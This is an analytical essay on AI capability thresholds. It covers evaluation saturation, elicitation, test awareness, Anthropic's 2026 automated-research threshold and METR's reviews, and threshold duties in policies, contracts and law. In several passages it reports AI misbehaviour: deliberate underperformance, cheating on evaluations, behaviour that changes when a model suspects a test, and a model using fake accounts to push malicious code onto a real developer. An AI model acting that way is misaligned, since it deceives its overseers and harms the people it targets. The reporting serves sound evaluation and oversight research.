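Models still fall short on some tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still distinguish a strong model from a skilled person, but they have no answer key, so evaluators need people to judge the results, and the judges may disagree.

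Saturation usually leads to false alarms under a rule like the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4, because a test that every model passes can't rule out a dangerous capability. The problem is worst for checklists. When the tests define the threshold, as in Anthropic's 2023 list for replication, a model that passes them all has crossed it, even if the tests turn out to be much too easy. Evaluators can't substitute harder tests without moving the threshold. If the definition is instead a comparison with a specialist or a theory of how harm arises, they can replace a saturated test without changing the definition.

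### When testers get too little out of the model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by giving it better prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. Evaluators who do this badly get scores that are too low, and may declare a dangerous model safe. A rule that requires safeguards whenever evaluators can't rule out danger gives no protection here, because they believe they have ruled it out.

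Small choices in how a question is asked can make the same model look better or worse. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from an earlier benchmark study that had shown the models some worked examples before each question. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On four others, which were sensitive to how the model formatted its answer, the correlation was only 0.25. Neither figure is precise, because only three models appeared in both studies.

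A test of dangerous capabilities has weaker construct validity if formatting affects the score, because a model that formats its answer wrongly could still help someone build a weapon. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required answers in a particular structured format. They recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and letting it try again if it can't.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer got its model to perform as well as it can. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score. OpenAI then answered a list of questions from METR about whether the results might be misleading, and the answers increased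 METR's confidence. These checks are much better than none, but part of the reassurance came from the company whose model was being tested.

Weak elicitation causes the most problems for definitions by typical case. A checklist can specify how much help the model gets, such as ten attempts with the best available tools, but a standard like "as useful as a mid-career engineer" doesn't. An engineer starts with years of practice, has colleagues to ask and spends weeks learning how the company works, while the model gets whatever the evaluators had time to set up. Two competent teams could reach opposite verdicts because they prepared the model differently, and they couldn't tell from the definition which preparation was fair.

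If a checklist requires a model to pass every item, the errors from weak elicitation add up. A capable model with a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent items has about a 40% chance of failing at least one and staying below the threshold. A threat model helps with both kinds of definition because it specifies who would use the model and with what resources, so evaluators can try at least as hard to elicit the capability as that person would.

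### When the model suspects a test

People drive more carefully during a driving test than on an ordinary evening, so the examiner learns more about how well they can drive than about how they usually will. AI models now often notice that they may be taking a test, which creates the same problem for evaluators.

A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on that awareness. In Anthropic's audits of its models, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model then judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it was judged to have done so in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

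The 43% figure doesn't measure how differently the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of that effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it believes nothing is real.

The missing estimate has already caused a dispute. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The newer models are safer if the cause was training, but if it was awareness,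 they may only be better at recognising tests.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to show its systems won't commit sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for the novice-weapons threshold than for thresholds about misaligned systems. In the weapons case, the user has the bad intentions, and evaluators only need the model to do its best. Their results will be misleading if a suspicious model deliberately does badly or withholds information it would give a real user. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.

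Theory-driven thresholds are hardest to test when the theory is about what a model would choose to do. The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings is based on a scenario in which an AI system with access to something valuable sees an opportunity for sabotage and takes it. Evaluators have to stage that opportunity, and the more closely they follow the scenario, the more it may look like a test. A list of programming tasks reveals less about what evaluators are testing, and a comparison based on a model's effect on a company's daily work requires no staging.

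An evaluator can estimate how much a model's behavior depends on suspecting a test by running the same scenario several times and varying only how realistic it looks. If the model behaves the same way each time, suspicion probably isn't what keeps it well behaved, although a model that recognizes every version as a test would also behave consistently. Records of a model's ordinary work involve no staging, but they rarely include situations where it could cause a catastrophe.

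## Deciding whether the line has been crossed: Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. In November, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Between those decisions, METR twice checked Anthropic's reasoning using nonpublic data. The threshold's definition also changed. In February, Anthropic compared a model with an entry-level researcher, but by the summer it had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress.

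### A survey of 16 people

For the February model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already saturated most of its tests of autonomous research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

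Asking the staff was reasonable, because someone who has handed work to a model every day for weeks knows things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how often it loses track of what a project is for. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if all 16 had answered that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, that result would have been consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one in six of their colleagues thinking that it could.

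METR found other problems with the survey when it reviewed the report in May. It thought the framing of the questions made the answers less reliable, and that the answer options were too coarse. A yes-or-no question, for instance, groups someone who thinks a model can do 10% of a job with someone who thinks it can do 90%. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how badly people judge the help they get from AI. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

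METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in some key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came months after the release, so a company can't rely on such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

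### When 1.97 is "not yet" 2

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. In it, the company disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident about this than before, because its best internal benchmarks were becoming less useful as its models improved.

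METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

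The figure 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would want to know that it is only 1.5% less. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its November review of the report, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

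That summer, outsiders had mostly indirect evidence, such as how much code Anthropic was producing. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. The company warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even if Kwa was right, the threshold could have been a long way off, because by the simple formula Cotra uses, researchers who work twice as fast speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

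For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) still relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to test the model on tasks that included open-ended research and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

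### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access to the evidence for the assessment it published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

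Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is little use for comparing models over several years, because the early models fail nearly all of its questions or the later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. METR calculated how much faster scores on the index had risen since October 2025 than before, and the answer depended on the method it used.

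| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Same data, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The range in the second row is so wide because somebody has to decide how much progress each extra point on a benchmark represents. Suppose one model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 60%, and the next raises it from 60% to 70%. Progress was steady if the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, but it sped up if the questions behind the second gain were much harder than those behind the first. METR tried several such assumptions, and most fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out this problem.

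METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, without a lasting change in pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even an outsider who knew everything about the released models might therefore have missed the change.

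Anthropic's threshold also depends on why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. As Brinsa relates, one researcher said some experiments used to go undone because each took a day or two to code, and that people now tested many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

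Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it covered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

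METR's independence matters because so much depends on its judgement. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation from the company. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

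### Not met on Monday, met on Tuesday

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

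On Monday 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On Tuesday, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

Both statements can be true because they are about different things. The system card is about one model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic didn't think was close to replacing all of its researchers. The filing is about the pace of progress from model to model, where a doubling counts even if the company only expects it. A town might have a rule to evacuate when the river reaches five metres or when forecasters expect it to. If the river is at 4.8 metres and heavy rain is coming, the mayor can truthfully say that it is below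 five metres and that it is time to evacuate.

In the filing, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

The two documents also have different readers. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, which gives the company a reason to warn them early. A system card accompanies a product launch, when the same company may be less keen to announce that it has crossed a danger threshold. This is a reason to compare what a company tells its customers with what it tells its investors, though it doesn't show that either statement was wrong.

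### What AI still couldn't do by itself

The judgement that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers fits what METR had found a few days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make very large contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But this is only weak evidence against a doubling in the pace of progress. A model with no good ideas of its own could still speed up research enormously if people had been spending most of their time writing code and setting up experiments.

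A more direct challenge to METR's estimate is that benchmarks may be a poor guide to real work. In March, METR had found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. But METR's November estimate is about how fast scores are rising, not how high they are. A constant gap between benchmark scores and real work would not affect the estimated speed-up. The estimate would be too high only if the gap had been growing, for example because developers were training their models more heavily on tasks with clear answers. METR itself was uncertain how its benchmark results related to wider abilities.

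### How a checklist would have ruled

With a checklist, Anthropic could have decided faster at every stage, but the answer would have depended on which list it used. It could have used the autonomy tests that its models had mostly saturated by February, or CoBench v2, a newer test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The Innermost Loop's *welcome to august 15 2026* (2026) puts the point of replacement at a score of 85% on CoBench v2. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for Model 2.

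| Date | Anthropic's judgement | If passing most of the older tests were enough | If the threshold were 85% on CoBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Not met | Met | Almost certainly not met, since later models scored far lower than 85% |
| August | Not met | Met | Not met, with a best score of 62.8% |
| November | Not met by Mythos 5.2, but met by the company | Met | Probably not met, since Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing researchers |

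The older tests would have raised a false alarm in February. Even METR, which was unimpressed by Anthropic's evidence, agreed at the time that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. The tests would have given the same result in August and November, so nobody could have used them to detect a change.

CoBench would have avoided the false alarm, but it tests only whether models can replace researchers. A company whose models scored 63% might already have doubled its pace by giving them to its researchers as assistants, and the list would not have detected that. The score also fell between Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5, so the older model would have crossed a 52% threshold but the newer one would not.

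Still, either list would have given outsiders something they could check. With a published pass mark and scores, a reader could have seen in August that Model 2 was 22 points short. Under Anthropic's actual threshold, the corresponding number was 1.97, and the public didn't learn it until November.

### Facts, measures and meanings

Anthropic and METR hardly disagreed about the raw facts. They looked at much of the same data, and both thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But they couldn't observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. That is also a question of fact, though no amount of access can answer it directly.

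More of the disagreement was about measurement. The estimates of 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.9 all come from benchmark scores, but they use different methods to convert those scores into a rate of progress. Better benchmarks could narrow that range. METR notes that Anthropic's existing ones are increasingly saturated, so the range could also widen.

The rest was about what the threshold means, which a better measurement wouldn't settle. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra summarized the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to automation. But Anthropic's policy also includes a comparison with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. The table shows the result of this comparison if METR is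 right that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up.

| Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 | Pace without AI's contribution | Actual pace ÷ pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2 |
| 2× (METR's central estimate) | 1.2× | 1.7 |
| 2.7× | 1.3× | 2 |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1 |

METR's central estimate is that AI has made progress only 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the policy requires this ratio to reach 2, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old pace. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in October, because one reads the policy more literally.

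The choice of earlier period also matters. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly. If the company's best earlier stretch was 25% faster than that average, twice the average is only 1.6 times the pace of the best stretch.

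The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders have to take this part of the decision on trust too.

The plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say confidently whether the true figure is above or below 2. The verdict therefore depends on what the company has to do when it is unsure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. For the research threshold, it instead had to observe or expect a doubling. Under the Opus 4 rule, Anthropic's private view in August that the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2 would have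 been enough to treat the threshold as met, about three months before the company told investors that it was.

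## Attaching duties to a threshold in company policy, contracts and law

Only Anthropic was responsible for deciding whether it had met its research threshold. Anyone who attaches duties to a threshold has to specify who decides whether it has been met and how much of that decision to make in advance. Lawyers call the second question the choice between rules and standards.

### Rules and standards

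A law can forbid drivers to exceed 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or to drive at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone drives, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, for one driver on one road. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, since courts and drivers don't have to work out what counts as excessive. Rules make more sense when the same situation comes up often, because the work of writing the rule is done once for thousands of cases.

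A drafter can do the same sum for a capability threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise threshold costs $10 million to develop and $100,000 per decision to apply. A vague one costs $1 million to write and $1 million per decision, because each decision needs its own investigation. The total costs are equal after ten decisions. A company that makes four decisions a year and has to rewrite its threshold every year would spend $10.4 million a year on the precise wording and $5 million on the vague one. If twelve such companies shared a threshold, the precise wording would cost $14.8 million a year in total and the vague one $49 million. Lawmakers therefore have more reason than any single company to pay for precision, provided the precise line is in the right place.

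Standards also become more precise with use. Once a court has ruled that 50 miles per hour was excessive on an icy bend, later drivers know that speed is likely to be judged excessive in similar conditions. Standards in company policies gain much less precision this way, because each company judges its own cases and keeps much of the reasoning confidential. Anthropic, for example, redacted the evidence for its decision on "dramatic acceleration", so other developers can't learn much from it about what the phrase means.

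A checklist is close to a rule, since the drafter settles nearly everything beforehand. A theory-driven threshold is usually closer to a standard, even when it includes a number. Anthropic's threshold is set at "double", but somebody still has to work out how fast the company would have moved without AI. A comparison with a typical case can be nearly a rule, such as "better than Claude Opus 4.5 on these ten tests", or a standard, such as "as useful as a mid-career engineer".

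The more vaguely a threshold is worded, the more its effect depends on who applies it, what they must do when the evidence is unclear, and whether anyone can challenge their decisions.

### What Anthropic has to do at its research threshold

Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold. It will complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It will also test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

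Anthropic had done part of this before it announced in November that it had met the threshold. It launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its public bounty programmes. One advantage of stating duties in advance is that a company can start on them while it is still arguing about the threshold. But this also means that meeting the threshold changed less than the word suggests. Most of these items come from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

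The policy's requirements for external review are firmer. Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer an almost unredacted copy of its risk report and ask for public comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, including any view that the company redacted too much, but can't reveal confidential details.

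This duty applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. In November, the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not, so, read literally, the policy could leave Anthropic without any model that makes the review compulsory. But elsewhere the policy lists external review among the company's plans at the threshold without mentioning individual models, so the more natural reading is that a review is due. Two days after the announcement, Zinner noted that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

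The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

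Neither duty covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet that may be the most likely situation, and it is the one where a single company's delay would slow everyone else least. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in general releases. Anthropic's shares rose on the news,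 according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The policy allows such a step, since it says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even when it doesn't have to. So a company with a lot of discretion can be more cautious than its policy requires. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the delay from the policy, and they would have had no grounds for complaint if Anthropic had waited two weeks or not at all.

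### Why Anthropic gave up its firmer promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised much more in this policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February rewrite lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and in another what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't promise to do alone. For example, protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments is now only a recommendation.

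Anthropic's official reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If only careful companies stop, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy assumed that a company would cross a visible line into danger. Karnofsky argues that there is instead a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic had been in that zone with biological weapons since it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halted in the grey zone might persuade nobody and appear to be raising a false alarm.

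Karnofsky saw no way to meet the old policy's next level of security within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. As GovAI points out, this also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. A company has more to gain from finding the evidence inconclusive when reaching a threshold has harsher consequences.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success. It got many parts of the company to work together on protecting its models against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, which Karnofsky doubts they would have done to the same degree otherwise. That goal was concrete and achievable, whereas staff found the next set of goals daunting and abstract. This supports attaching firm duties that a company can carry out, but not necessarily weak ones.

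GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading company considered the danger serious, while a report in which the company admits high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less notice. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

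Anthropic's old policy did not fully bind the company, because it allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI thought a real pause was unlikely even before Anthropic rewrote the policy, and prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

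The argument that strict consequences distort judgments about whether a threshold has been met is convincing, and the events of 2026 fit it. Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold with only modest duties attached, though it could have argued that it hadn't. (It was also about to sell shares, so its duties to investors may explain the announcement equally well.) But Anthropic removed the distortion by weakening the consequences, when it could have kept them and given the decision to someone who wouldn't bear them. Anthropic's policy says that third-party oversight is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

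### How much the twelve frameworks leave open

Other companies have kept at least as much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

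The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. The scoring also favors rules over standards, because "we may" earned fewer points than "we will". SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. It graded Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But none gave a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse had to meet, such as blocking 99% of attempted jailbreaks. Outsiders can therefore often find out who will make the decision, but not what would lead them to decide against going ahead.

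Some companies' frameworks became vaguer over time. Google DeepMind had described its research threshold as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds to suit its product, but a company that publishes no reason for such a change can't easily rebut the suspicion.

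Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

Those conditions are better than none, but the last one is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 50%, OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with OpenAI and go down further. The only thing preventing this is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

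### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, as defined in its charter.

The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" made the AGI threshold a standard, and OpenAI, the party applying it, could have gained by announcing AGI early, because Microsoft would then have lost its rights to the most valuable systems. Under a safety framework, an AI company usually has the opposite incentive, since it gains by finding that its model is below a dangerous-capability threshold.

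The two companies later added a profit threshold. Under a 2023 agreement, reported by The Information in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The clause protected investors from losing access before OpenAI could pay them back, and profit is a sensible measure for that purpose. It is a poor definition of general intelligence, since a company might make $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising, and a system that could do every human job would earn nothing if its maker gave it away. The companies could also still disagree about whether the threshold had been met, because a system only had to be capable of generating the money.

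In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the verdict matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Only some terms still depended on the panel, including how long OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue and how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods. A panel removes the conflict of interest but doesn't define AGI, so its members could have disagreed for the same reasons as everyone else.

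An April 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs until 2032. When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" that September, his remark therefore didn't affect what either company owed the other. A year earlier, it would have raised the legal question of whether OpenAI was declaring AGI.

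Dates solved the problem because the companies only needed to divide money, which they could do without knowing what AGI is. Not all safety duties can rely on dates alone, because dangerous abilities don't appear at predictable times, but some can. Anthropic, for example, has to publish a risk report every three to six months whether or not it thinks it has crossed a threshold, so it can't avoid that duty by deciding that it hasn't.

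### Europe's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

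The Act combines all three forms of definition. Its basic test is a comparison with a typical case. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act adds a rule that presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, using a list of criteria in an annex. The theory is in the definition of systemic risk, which refers to foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security and society.

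The rule avoids much argument. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

Developers can stay below the figure without trying to. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then two years after one company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations, another can match it with about a ninth as many. The figure also doesn't include the computing power a model uses to answer questions, so a developer could stay below it by training a smaller model and letting it think for longer. The presumption also covers any large model, even if it was trained badly and isn't very capable. The Commission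 can change the figure, but only after it notices a problem.

The comparison with the most advanced models has a different weakness, because those models change over time. A model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2025 is just as dangerous in 2027, but by then it may be far behind the most advanced models.

The annex is meant to cover models that the other tests miss. Its seven criteria are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. They have no weights, and some have little to do with one another. A translation tool with 10,000 business customers in the EU meets the test for reach but may be harmless, while a dangerous model that one laboratory uses in private has almost no reach. These flaws would make the annex a very poor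 checklist. But the Commission has to consider the criteria rather than add them up, and it must give reasons for its decision, which a developer can challenge in court. Used this way, a list of factors helps limit how officials apply a standard, and the missing weights matter less.

### What the American state laws leave to the companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses rules to decide whom it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the main duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

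The law defines the danger itself in terms of harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

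This is a theory of how harm arises, with stipulated numbers, and it leaves gaps. A thousand ransomware attacks that each do $1 million of damage add up to $1 billion, but they aren't covered because no single incident comes close. The list also omits a doubling in the pace of AI research, which harms nobody directly but could bring the listed dangers closer. The main duties don't apply to a well-funded start-up that has a powerful model but little revenue.

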